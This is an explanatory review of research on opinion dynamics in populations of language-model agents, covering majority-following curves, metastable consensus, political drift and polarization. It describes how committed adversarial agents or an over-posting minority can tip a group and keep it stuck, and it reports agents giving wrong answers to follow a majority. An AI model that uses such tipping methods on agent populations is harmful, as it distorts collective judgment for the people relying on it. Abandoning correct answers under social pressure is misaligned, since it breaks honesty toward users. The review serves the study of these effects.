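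All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) used the same prompt with six models, some of them much newer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 always followed even weak majorities, at every group size. β stayed at about 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model but still declined for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, with estimated limits of roughly 900, 1,600 and 1,600 agents.

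Itkin's limits are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because he looked for the group size at which β falls below 1 and no majority lasts. DeepSeek has no limit by that standard. By the stricter standard of ½ log N, a β of 1.9 supports unanimity in groups of up to about 45 agents, although a much larger group would still settle at a 97 percent majority.

The two studies also explain the decline in β differently. De Marzo and his co-authors asked the models to name the most frequent letter in a list. The length of the list hardly affected accuracy, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had almost no majority force, did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. They concluded that the decline came from the social framing of the task rather than poor counting. Itkin added the totals for each side to the prompt, and GPT-4o's majority force then stopped falling with group size. He attributes the limit to the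 difficulty of detecting a weak majority in a long list.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Itkin also found that GPT-4o could identify the more common opinion equally well at all group sizes when asked only that. Apparently the model can count, but does not do so reliably when asked to choose an opinion to support. Agents would not need to count on a website that displays vote totals, so even GPT-4o agents might have no size limit there.

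### Questions on which the model has a view

An agent has no reason to resist a majority that picks the letter k. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models on choices where they did have preferences: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon. The researchers had each model fill the gap in a sentence 100 times and recorded which words it used. They then offered it pairs of words and told it that every other participant (one, two, five or ten of them) had chosen the word it had picked less often on its own.

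When the rival was another word the model often produced, ten participants raised the rival's share by 49 percentage points on average. When the model had never produced the rival, the rise was 30 points for a word close in meaning to the model's favourite and zero for a word far from it in meaning. Going from one participant to five had a clear effect, but going from five to ten changed the averages by less than three points. This suggests that once a handful of participants have spoken, the proportion backing a word matters more than the number, which is the assumption behind P(m).

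Evidence is mixed on whether agents follow the majority when a question has a correct answer. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) asked models simple questions about images, such as how two lines compare with a third. Models that answered correctly alone often gave the wrong answer after reading that others had given it, and a few almost always did. Replacing a fifth of the wrong answers with correct ones greatly weakened the effect. By contrast, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports almost no conformity on clear perceptual questions in two Llama models. A third model, gpt-oss-120B, conformed only when the prompt named the famous psychological experiment behind the test. Some conformity in such tests may therefore be imitation of published results.

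Capability also has a different effect when questions have right answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), seven other agents answered before the model did. When none of them gave the right answer, small models followed the wrong one in 27.8 percent of cases and large models in 7.1 percent. De Marzo and his co-authors found the reverse for arbitrary letters, where better models followed the majority more closely. Both results can hold, because knowledge gives a model a reason to reject a wrong answer but not an arbitrary letter.

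A strong built-in leaning can produce agreement without any social influence. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a grid, where each saw its four neighbours' "yes" or "no" answers and chose its own. In all three small models he tested, the leaning affected answers far more than the neighbours did. Given the values he fitted for Llama 3.1 8B at its least random setting, an agent would answer "yes" about 94 percent of the time even if all its neighbours answered "no".

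### Groups that stay stuck against their leaning

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens when the leaning and the majority pull in opposite directions. They replaced the letters with 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, and tested nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The procedure otherwise stayed almost the same, and the response curve gained one term:

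P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The number h is the built-in leaning, which is positive if the model favours the first option. It acts like a fixed amount added to the visible majority. With h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split responds as though 55 percent held the first option. Economists have already applied spin models with such a term to human groups, and *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts them to debates among language models.

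One of the pairs was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 70 percent started with biological sex classification, some groups moved to self-identification and others moved to near-unanimity for biological sex classification. When 90 percent started with it, virtually all groups stayed there. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" always ended with renewable energy, whatever the starting split. On the gender pair, the starting majority never determined where groups of the small model Llama 3.1 8B ended up.

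Physicists call a state metastable if it persists for a long time although a more favoured state exists. The formula shows when this can happen. A large group settles where

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If h is positive but small and β is above 1, the equation has three solutions: a large majority for the favoured option, a large majority against it, and a dividing point between them. A group on either side of the dividing point moves away from it. As h grows, the dividing point moves closer to the majority against the favoured option, until these two solutions merge and disappear. The group then always returns to a majority for the favoured option.

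At the moment of merging, the curve on the right just touches the line on the left, so both have the same slope. The slope of the curve is β(1 − m²). Setting it equal to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β), with the minus sign because the majority opposes the leaning. Putting this value back into the equation gives the largest h at which a group can remain stuck:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

where artanh reverses tanh. For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

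With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the group can therefore get stuck on the option it leans against. An agent that sees an even split chooses the favoured option 60 percent of the time, but if more than about 60 percent of the group start with the other option, the group settles with about 96 percent holding that option. With h = 0.4, the group moves to the favoured option even if every agent starts with the other one. The first agent to update has an 8 percent chance of choosing the favoured option, and each such choice makes the next more likely.

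A stronger majority force can hold a group against a much stronger leaning. The last column shows how often an agent with a leaning exactly at the limit would choose its favoured option when the others are evenly split:

| β | Largest leaning h | Choice of favoured option at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini and about 30 percent for ChatGPT (GPT-5 mini). De Marzo and colleagues checked the calculation on 20 random pairs for each model, starting groups with 95 percent of agents against the leaning. The limit correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed against the leaning from those on which they returned to it.

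A finite group would eventually leave a metastable state by chance, but in the Curie-Weiss model the expected wait grows exponentially with group size, so thousands of agents could stay stuck almost indefinitely. In this study, which tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents, β stayed the same or rose slightly with group size, while the leaning tended to weaken. Together with Itkin's measurements, this suggests that the majority force fell with group size in the earlier experiment because of a weakness in older models.

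The exact shares are less certain, because rewording the introduction to the prompt changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the limit, although the curve kept its shape. GPT-5 mini ran with minimal reasoning and Gemini with none, so agents that reason at length before choosing may behave differently.

### Lasting effects of temporary committed agents

Where two stable states exist, the one a group settles in depends on its history, as it did for some word pairs in the naming game. Physicists call this hysteresis. For example, a piece of iron stays magnetized after the magnet that aligned it is gone, and reversing its magnetization takes a magnetic field in the opposite direction.

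To look for this effect, De Marzo and his co-authors added committed agents to groups of 50 ordinary ones. They began with 30 committed agents on one side, reduced the number step by step to zero, built it up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the process. With the gender pair and Gemma 3 27B, the group held its position until the number of opposing committed agents reached a tipping point, then switched abruptly. On the way back, it switched at a different point. The group could therefore hold either position with the same number of committed agents, depending on which side had been stronger before. The agents had no memory, but the list of current choices preserved the outcome of earlier rounds.

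In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the study's formula implies that a group of 50 holding its favoured option would switch after about 15 agents committed to the other option joined. The group would not switch back if those agents then left, but adding about six agents committed to the original option would bring it back.

De Marzo and colleagues write that in some cases fewer than 10 percent adversarial agents can tip a group of 50 or more, especially for opinion pairs deep in the metastable region. Their main demonstration used a much larger share, adding 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary ones, or 41 percent of the combined group. The group kept its new position after they left. Thirty-five was probably more than necessary, because the group also switched in the gradual test, which never used more than 30. For a pair outside the metastable region, renewable against non-renewable energy,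 even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect.

The formula also does not support the claim about pairs deep in the region. If the model has no leaning, the number of committed agents needed is about 10 percent of the number of ordinary agents at β = 1.5, 19 percent at β = 2 and 41 percent at β = 4. A leaning against the committed agents raises these figures. A tenth is enough only where the majority force is weak and the leaning slight, or where the committed agents push for the opinion the model already favours. Even elsewhere, chance may help them in a group of 50. A strong majority force therefore makes any consensus, good or bad, harder to overturn.

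### How a group could arrive there unaided

In these experiments, the researchers chose the starting majority or added agents to create one. The results therefore show that a group can stay with an option its agents lean against, but not that it would reach that state by itself. Chance is unlikely to produce the necessary majority in a large group. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the wrong option needs a starting majority of about 60 percent. If 50 agents made their first choices by coin toss, this would happen about 6 percent of the time. If their leaning led them to choose the favoured option 60 percent of the time, it would happen about 0.1 percent of the time. For 1,000 agents tossing coins, the probability is below one in a billion.

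A change of model is a more plausible route. A population might settle on an option its model favours, and the operators might then install a new version that leans slightly the other way. The new agents would still see the old majority, and if their leaning is below the limit, they would keep following that majority. The same could happen when new evidence changes what a single agent would answer, or when agents join a site where people have already voted. De Marzo and his co-authors did not test any of these cases, but each follows from the response curve if the curve holds outside the laboratory.

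A minority can also look like a majority. According to the study, an agent responds to the opinions it sees, whatever the true composition of the group. Suppose that 20 percent of agents hold the less favoured option but write 65 percent of the posts that others read. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that judged the group by those posts would adopt the minority's option with probability 0.69. A ranking system that promotes the most active accounts could unintentionally create this situation.

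Other experiments have produced unfavourable outcomes without a starting majority, including the reversals that Flint and colleagues found in the naming game. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models revised the probability they gave to a claim after reading another agent's estimate, then used these responses to simulate 10,000 agents. With four of the models, the population became confident in false claims regardless of network structure, because small upward shifts in each exchange added up. Neither study let agents see the whole group, so a visible majority might stop such a drift early or, once the drift had gone far enough, entrench it.

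### What "misaligned" means here

In AI safety, a misaligned system acts against the values or intentions of the people it should serve. De Marzo and colleagues instead call a group misaligned when it departs from the position it would reach if its opinions started evenly split. By this definition, a group stuck on pasta is misaligned if its model leans toward pizza. Their list includes that pair, along with "liberal" and "conservative", "pro-life" and "pro-choice", and "capitalism" and "socialism". People disagree deeply about the political pairs, and a model's leaning does not settle which side is right. If Gemma leaned toward biological sex classification, a group of Gemma agents that settled on the opposite position would count as misaligned.

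The leaning, h, is also an uncertain standard. The study estimates it from answers given in front of a list of other agents, so it need not match what an agent says when questioned alone. It may also partly reflect the wording of the prompt. When Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann studied dialogues between models in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), they had to separate a model's default stance on a topic from a general tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contained.

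To show that conformity can override safety training, researchers would need to test pairs in which one option is plainly harmful or false. Models probably have their strongest leanings on such pairs, so groups would be least likely to get stuck on the wrong option. The renewable energy groups always recovered, and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that models did not move toward answers far from their own. But a strong leaning does not guarantee recovery, because a majority force of 4 can keep a group on the majority's option despite a leaning of 99 to 1 the other way.

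It is more accurate to say that a population can get stuck against its leaning, which is still a serious problem for anyone who tests agents one at a time. Two populations of the same model could hold opposite positions on abortion or policing only because they started differently. Mixing models would not necessarily prevent this or balance the outcome, because most of the nine models leaned the same way on most pairs.

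## Agents that exchange arguments: 9,600 simulated communities

In the experiments so far, agents mostly saw words or votes without reasons. Agents on a discussion site would also read arguments. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that send one another reasons, and tested whether a model borrowed from magnetism could still predict what the groups do.

Each group has 32 agents that run the same language model with different personas. For political statements, a persona is a short profile based on a real survey respondent, covering traits such as age, region, religion, politics and personality. For mathematics, each agent instead gets the worked solution to a different problem, which serves as its expertise. A network links each agent to a few others, and every link is either friendly or unfriendly.

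Each agent first answers the question alone, choosing between two options. It must answer immediately, without reasoning. The software runs the prompt five times and averages the answers, so an agent's opinion takes one of six values between −1 and 1. The agent then writes two sentences giving its position and main reason. Its neighbours receive this message under a heading that identifies the source as one they tend to agree with or one they tend to disagree with. Every agent then answers again, and the cycle runs for eight rounds.

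Agents have no memory of earlier rounds and see only the latest messages. Without messages, an agent would get the same prompt every time, and its answers would vary only by chance. The first answers therefore show how the agents would answer without contact, and any systematic change after that comes from the messages.

The researchers simulated 9,600 groups, using four small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), 40 competition mathematics problems, 20 political statements and ten networks. They ran each combination of model, question and network four times. They kept only questions on which agents' repeated answers varied a lot, because messages can hardly change an answer that is always the same. The results therefore apply to questions that a model answers inconsistently.

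### Net opinion and conviction

El and colleagues describe a group of N agents with two numbers. If oᵢ is the opinion of agent i, then

net opinion: n = (o₁ + o₂ + … + o_N)/N

conviction: c = (o₁² + o₂² + … + o_N²)/N

If 16 agents always agree with a statement and 16 always disagree, the net opinion n is 0 and the conviction c is 1. If half the agents have an opinion of 0.2 and half have −0.2, n is still 0, but c is only 0.04. The study calls the first state polarization and the second indifference. Consensus means high conviction with a net opinion far from zero.

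Conviction rose over the eight rounds for every model and both kinds of question. Indifferent groups became rarer and consensus became steadily more common. However, these labels are relative, because the third of observations with the lowest conviction for each model and type of question counted as indifferent, even if their conviction was high. For GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the cutoff was 0.96, so a group would count as indifferent if 29 agents gave the same answer all five times and the other three did so four times out of five. For the same model, a net opinion above 0.375 counted as consensus, so a 70–30 split qualified.

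### Correct answers and political drift

On mathematics questions, wrong majorities became right more often than right majorities became wrong. This was true of all four models, though Llama groups improved the least.

Political statements have no correct answer, so the researchers labelled positions as left-leaning or right-leaning and recorded which side each group's net opinion was on:

| Model | Right-leaning groups at the start | Right-leaning groups at the end | Moved left to right | Moved right to left |
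|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | 75% | 96% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52% | 67% | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 37% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | slightly under 53% | 13% | 15% |

This analysis used 12 of the 20 statements. Agreement was the right-leaning answer for six and the left-leaning answer for six, so a habit of agreeing or disagreeing could not be mistaken for political drift. This balance was necessary because Llama groups drifted toward one answer label regardless of what it stood for. The share of groups favoring the other label fell from 39 to 16 percent.

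The evidence for a rightward drift is weaker than you might expect from the number of runs. Each model had 480 groups in this analysis, but only 40 per statement. GPT-4o-mini's increase is about 34 groups, so a single statement could account for all of it, and three statements could account for Gemma's. The labels are also coarse. For example, phasing out farm subsidies counts as right-leaning, though a model might favour it for reasons that have little to do with party politics.

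### The update rule

To predict an agent's next answer, El and colleagues treat each neighbour's position as +1 or −1. Let F be the sum of the friendly neighbours' positions and U the sum of the unfriendly neighbours' positions. The probability that the agent chooses +1 is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−H)), with H = g + β₀(F + U) + β⁺F − β⁻U

The number g is the agent's built-in leaning on the question, which the researchers estimate from numerical summaries of the persona and the question. Of the three couplings, β₀ is the pull of any neighbour, β⁺ is the extra pull of a friendly one, and β⁻ is the push from an unfriendly one. A friendly neighbour therefore has a total weight of β₀ + β⁺, and an unfriendly one β₀ − β⁻. Suppose these weights are 1 and 0.2, and the agent has no leaning (g = 0). If two friendly neighbours hold +1 and one unfriendly neighbour holds −1, H is 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the agent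 chooses +1 with probability 0.86.

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the majority-following experiments, except that agents respond to their own neighbours instead of the whole group. On political statements, the fitted weight of a friendly neighbour ranged from 0.99 for Gemma to 3.00 for GPT-4o-mini. Only GPT-4o-mini agents clearly moved away from unfriendly neighbours, with a weight of −0.47. Gemma and Llama agents moved slightly toward unfriendly neighbours, even though the prompt described these neighbours as sources the persona tends to disagree with. Without much repulsion, two camps are unlikely to stay apart unless the personas themselves lean strongly in opposite directions. All the fitted rules also lie in the range where a slight majority tends to grow, which is consistent with the rise in conviction.

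For mathematics questions, the researchers fitted separate couplings for neighbours with right and wrong answers. Friendly neighbours pulled harder when they were right. For GPT-4o-mini, their coupling was 2.29 when they were correct and 1.98 when they were incorrect. Unfriendly neighbours pushed harder when they were wrong. Good reasons may be more persuasive, but the rule doesn't include the text of the messages, so it can't be used to confirm this. The prompt also forbade agents to work through the problem, so the messages may have supplied reasoning that an agent could have done alone. Also, g is a rough estimate. If it doesn't capture an agent's own ability to recognise the right answer, the fit may attribute that ability to the neighbours.

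### How well the rule predicts

Agents rarely change sides, so always predicting no change is usually correct. To prevent such a forecast from scoring well, El and colleagues use balanced accuracy. They group the observed steps by whether the agent switched or stayed and by which answer it ended up with, then average the accuracy across the four groups, so always predicting no change scores 50 percent.

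The three-coupling rule scored 75 to 86 percent when predicting one round ahead. A rule in which agents respond only to the group average scored 54 to 74 percent, so it helps to know who is connected to whom. When the three-coupling rule predicted the whole run from only the initial answers, it scored 61 to 77 percent. For Qwen on political statements, assuming that nobody changes sides did about as well over a whole run, as measured by plain accuracy.

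The researchers also built a group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and fitted the rule again. Predicting one round ahead on new questions, the rule scored 82 percent on politics and 80 percent on mathematics. Over a whole run, it scored 70 and 67 percent, and the group-average rule did slightly better on mathematics, at 71 percent. The test, which used one network and one run per question, shows that the form of the rule also suits newer models. The published results do not include the direction in which these agents drifted politically.

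### Identical groups with different outcomes

The four runs of each combination often had different outcomes, even though they used the same personas, question and network. They differed only in the random sampling of the model's words. As in small naming-game groups, when opinion is almost evenly split, a few chance answers can decide which way it shifts.

El and colleagues therefore also used the rule to forecast how often each type of outcome would occur, such as a lasting majority or a switch of sides, without predicting which groups would have it. On new questions, these forecasts were off by about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics.

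Occasionally the network determined whether a group switched sides. On one question, a group connected in a random network stayed on its initial side in all four runs, but the same agents switched sides in all four runs when connected in a square grid. The grid had only friendly links, so either its shape or the absence of unfriendly links could explain the difference.

### The speed of agreement and the point of agreement

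DeGroot's averaging rule predicts both how fast a group agrees and which opinion it settles on. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested the two predictions separately in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. They connected 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in networks and had them discuss topics such as bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia for 80 rounds. They prompted each agent to give its own previous opinion a set weight, usually 60 or 80 percent, and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours. A second language model scored the messages on a scale from "against" to "for".

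In theory, the time needed for disagreement to halve is

ln 2/(−ln λ)

where λ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights. It lies between 0 and 1 and is generally smaller in better-connected networks. If λ is 0.9, disagreement halves about every 6.6 rounds. The agents' measured halving times closely matched this formula.

The theory also predicts that the group will settle on an average of the starting opinions, with more weight for agents in central positions. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, this prediction was right 32 percent of the time, no better than the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Agents that began in favour of bitcoin often turned against it, while those that began against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, opinions tended to shift toward approval.

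A small change to DeGroot's rule shows how the speed can fit when the destination does not. Suppose that each agent also moves a little toward the model's default stance b in every round:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − k)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)] + kb

This is Friedkin and Johnsen's rule with a shared anchor in place of each agent's own first opinion. With λ = 0.9, a pull of k = 0.02 toward the default stance reduces the halving time only from 6.6 to 5.5 rounds. The pull is too weak to notice in any single round, but after 80 rounds the default stance accounts for 80 percent of the group's position and the starting opinions for only 20 percent.

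Other experiments support this explanation. Brockers and colleagues had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics, and in all six models the default stance explained more of the opinion changes than any other single factor. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of person Noah is. They had invented Noah, so a model should have no stance on the question. DeGroot's rule described groups of five DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly but fitted Mistral Large agents poorly. This was an easier test than that of Yazici and colleagues, who fixed the weights in advance, because He, Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the finished discussions.

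### Like-minded agents that change sides

Agents may also drift toward a default stance when nobody disagrees with them. Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026), in *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, paired agents with the same strong opinion and had them exchange 20 messages. They reasoned that neither agent should change its mind, because neither would hear from an opponent. They used nine models and eight American political topics, with 50 conversations for each side. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play conservatives, so its results cover only liberal pairs.

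Many agents changed sides, mostly from conservative to liberal. When agents running a version of Mixtral started with the conservative position on climate change, at least one expressed a liberal view in 92 percent of conversations. None switched when they started with the liberal position. Groups of five conservative agents drifted in 96 percent of conversations, and groups of ten in 86 percent. Questionnaires given to single agents with the same personas detected little of this shift.

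Some of the contrast with the questionnaires comes from the scoring. Coppolillo and colleagues averaged the ten questionnaire answers but used the largest deviation in each conversation, so one stray message in 20 could set the score. The results also depended on which language model graded the messages. A second grader found liberal drift about as often in the Mixtral conversations, but it also found conservative drift in 30 percent of the liberal ones, where the first grader had found none. Whenever the grader detected a new opinion, the software rewrote the agent's instructions to match, so a slip or a grading error could become permanent. The difference between the two directions was still large with both graders.

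In several cases only one of the two agents changed sides, so agents cannot merely have been copying their partners. Whether they needed a partner at all is less clear. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in a different setting in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. Six agents with Korean personas, three on each side of a policy question, debated for three rounds. With GPT-6 Sol, 35 to 50 percent of the agents changed sides. The researchers then repeated the debates but showed each agent only its own earlier contributions. With five of the six models they tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as in the original debates.

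Drift that also happens when an agent talks only to itself is not an emergent shift. The drift that Coppolillo and colleagues found may be partly of this kind. The changes in El and colleagues' groups cannot be, because those agents had no memory and got anything new only from messages. El and colleagues also used questions on which the models wavered, and Jang and colleagues found that, with GPT-6 Sol, other agents mattered mostly on the one question that divided the personas.

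### Why the drifts point in different directions

The rightward drift in one study doesn't contradict the leftward drift in another, because the two set-ups differ in almost every way. The simplest difference is how much room the groups had to move. A group made up entirely of strong conservatives can hardly move further right, while El and colleagues' groups had mixed personas and could move either way. This doesn't explain everything, since Gemma groups were mostly right-leaning at the start and became more so.

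Coppolillo and colleagues also tested none of the same models as El and colleagues, using larger versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), agents playing Republicans and Democrats drifted toward the view that the model expressed without a persona, even when they talked only to allies. That view was usually closer to the Democrats' position, but when further training changed it, the agents drifted toward the new view. Brockers and colleagues likewise changed where discussions on climate change ended up by training Mixtral on posts with a chosen opinion. The direction of drift can therefore change from one version of a model to the next.

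Prompts and personas can matter just as much. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), one wording of the agents' profiles produced an average shift of −0.44 scale points, compared with −0.09 across all wordings. Jang and colleagues found that a one-line reminder of an agent's starting position sharply reduced opinion shifts in every model. Group make-up can also change the result. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that two agents from the same party did not radicalize each other, but attitudes grew stronger in some debates after a neutral agent joined.

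Finally, the two studies used different kinds of questions. Coppolillo and colleagues chose well-known disputes, such as abortion and climate change, on which a model may have a firm default stance. El and colleagues discarded questions with predictable answers, which probably removed many of the questions on which a model's default stance is strongest. Neither result supports a general claim that groups of agents drift left or right.

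### Forecasting a shift

To forecast which way opinions will shift, testers need to start with the exact model, instructions and question that the deployed agents will use. They should also compare communicating agents with agents that continue alone for the same number of turns, because some changes appear only after several turns, even without contact.

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, made such a comparison with groups of ten agents and a question about subsidies for electric vehicles. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. It started at 0.47 and changed as follows over 20 rounds:

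| Model | After discussion | After answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The Claude agents converged just as much without discussion as with it, even though they seemed to persuade one another. GPT-4.1 agents moved apart when left alone, so a simple before-and-after comparison would understate the large effect discussion had on them. When Claude Opus 5 agents were given personas firmly committed to one side, all of them stayed on their assigned side when alone, but 40 percent had crossed over after discussion. This shift depended on contact, so tests of isolated agents would have missed it.

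The effect of starting opinions depends on how strongly the model leans towards its default stance and how strongly the agents influence one another. In Jang and colleagues' debates, groups ended close together on six of seven questions, whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split. But De Marzo and colleagues' groups could stay with a starting majority even when their model leaned against it. When the leaning is weak and social influence is strong, a forecaster also needs to know what the agents have already said to one another.

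## Agents that choose whom to talk to: polarization among 1,000 agents

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which agents could hear one another. People on social networks partly decide this themselves by following and unfollowing accounts. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave agents a similar choice, and the agents sorted themselves into two opposed camps. *Nature Communications* published the final version in October 2026 with "human-like" removed from the title, as *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*.

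The main simulations had 1,000 agents, all running GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each simulation dealt with one issue: party allegiance, gun control or a ban on abortion. Each agent had a position on a five-level scale (left, moderate left, neutral, moderate right, right) but no age, job or other persona. At the start, 40 percent were neutral, 20 percent were moderate left, 20 percent were moderate right, 10 percent were left and 10 percent were right. Agents had four contacts on average, which the software assigned without regard to opinion.

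Each agent begins a round by writing about 50 words in support of its position. It then sees a contact's position and reasons, and says whether it would enjoy continuing the exchange. If it says no, it gets a random new partner. Next, the agent may write its partner a short message to persuade it. Finally, each agent reads the messages from its contacts, picks one of the five positions again and gives its reasons, which it carries into the next round. The prompts in the main runs contain no instruction to prefer like-minded partners.

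### Two camps, with a lean to the left

After about 40 rounds, far fewer agents were neutral:

| Issue | Neutral at the start | Neutral at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Party allegiance | 40% | 22.5% |
| Gun control | 40% | 0.4% |
| Abortion ban | 40% | 5.1% |

The others had divided into a left and a right camp, and the left camp was larger on every issue.

To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents that already shared an opinion and had one try to persuade the other, much as Coppolillo and colleagues did. Right-leaning agents still sometimes moved to the left, while left-leaning agents never moved to the right. Some of these moves were contradictory. One right-wing agent read a message praising conservatives for supporting economic growth and personal responsibility, and concluded that liberals better represented those values. Agents also contradicted themselves when writing reasons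 and messages, but most often when updating their opinions. Right-leaning agents made more of these errors than left-leaning ones.

The researchers then had each agent check whether its messages matched its opinion and whether its changes of opinion were plausible. If a message or change failed the check, the agent had to try again. More than 60 percent of opinion updates failed at least once. The procedure reduced inconsistency by 9 to 52 percent, depending on the issue, and the two camps became about equal in size.

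Piao and colleagues conclude that polarization comes from the interaction, not the model's bias. The test supports the weaker conclusion that the bias explains why one camp was larger. The last check is worded for agents that have changed their minds, and an agent that runs out of retries skips the step. Both features make agents less likely to change their opinions, which would help a shrinking camp survive.

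The direction of the lean depended on the model, as did the political drift in El and colleagues' arguing groups. Populations of GPT-4o and ChatGLM agents leaned left, and Llama 3 populations leaned right. Claude 3 answered only about a tenth of the political prompts, so the researchers left it out.

### The effect of choosing partners

Contact between members of the same camp rose by 157 to 383 percent, until it made up 48.5 to 88.3 percent of all contact. Part of that rise would occur even if agents paired at random. With 30 percent of agents in each camp at the start, random pairing would make 18 percent of contacts same-camp. If all the neutral agents then joined one of two equal camps, random pairing would make it 50 percent, an increase of 178 percent without any preference for like-minded partners (homophily). The low end of the reported range is therefore weak evidence of homophily,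 but the high end is strong evidence. On gun control and abortion, the researchers also found clearly more links within the camps than random linking would produce. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Macy, 2026) reports homophily among agents on a live platform too.

The best evidence that choice matters is that one camp grew to about 75 percent of the population when agents couldn't choose their partners and always talked either to random agents or only to their original contacts. Choosing partners seems to protect the smaller camp, because its members then hear mostly from one another.

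These runs included no isolated agents for comparison, so we can't tell whether conversation caused agents to initially leave the neutral position. Making the model's output less random, by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, reduced polarization. Agents also replaced only 1.3 percent of their links per round, less than half the usual rate.

### What bounded confidence predicts

Bounded confidence models also assume that agents attend mainly to those nearby, so they might seem to explain the two camps. But they predict a different result from this starting point. Number the five positions from −2 to 2, let everyone hear everyone, and let each agent average all opinions at most one level from its own, as in Hegselmann and Krause's rule:

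| Round | Strong positions (10% each) | Moderate positions (20% each) | Neutral (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2 | ±1 | 0 |
| 1 | ±1.33 | ±0.57 | 0 |
| 2 | ±0.83 | ±0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | ±0.22 | ±0.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The whole population becomes neutral in four rounds. A wider limit also ends with everyone neutral, and with a limit below one level no agent changes its opinion. Two camps never form, because the largest group is in the middle and averaging moves the others toward it.

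The language-model agents instead eventually divided into two camps, even when 80 percent of them started out neutral and none held a strong position. The classical model's selective attention fits this result, but its averaging does not, so something else must push agents away from neutral. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) lists other classical models that include such a force, in which agents either amplify one another's views or move away from opinions they dislike.

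In the simulations, agents became more extreme after contact with more radical members of their own camp, as they would if they simply averaged their opinions with those of their contacts. Contact with opponents sometimes also made agents more extreme, which averaging can't explain, but this happened to only 0.8 to 2.1 percent of them. That seems too rare to explain why agents left the middle. A simpler possibility is that the model doesn't stay neutral for long when it has to give reasons and read arguments. When the topic was whether the Earth is flat, the agents had no reason to form two camps, but they still left the middle, and all of them strongly rejected the idea within ten rounds.

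*Agent-based Modeling* (2026) describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which language-model agents on fixed networks matched observed polarization more closely than bounded confidence or Friedkin and Johnsen's model did. The agents may therefore still be realistic even though they fit bounded confidence poorly.

### Attempts to reduce polarization

Piao and colleagues also tried to undo the split. They took the population that had discussed party allegiance, intervened after round 35 and compared it five rounds later with a population they had left alone. Their polarization score is the average distance from neutral,

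s = 2f₋₂ + f₋₁ + f₁ + 2f₂

where f₋₂ is the share of agents on the far left, f₂ the share on the far right, and so on. The score runs from 0 to 2.

Changing the network had little effect on the score. It fell by about 2 percent when agents could hear only moderate members of the opposing camp. Pairing agents at random also lowered it, but only because the right-wing camp became more moderate. This is consistent with the earlier runs in which random contact let one side dominate.

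Prompts that encouraged agents to talk to people with diverse opinions also had little effect, probably because an agent meets someone new only after declining a current partner, and by round 35 most partners were like-minded. Agents that had become willing to talk to anyone kept their existing contacts, and the network stopped changing.

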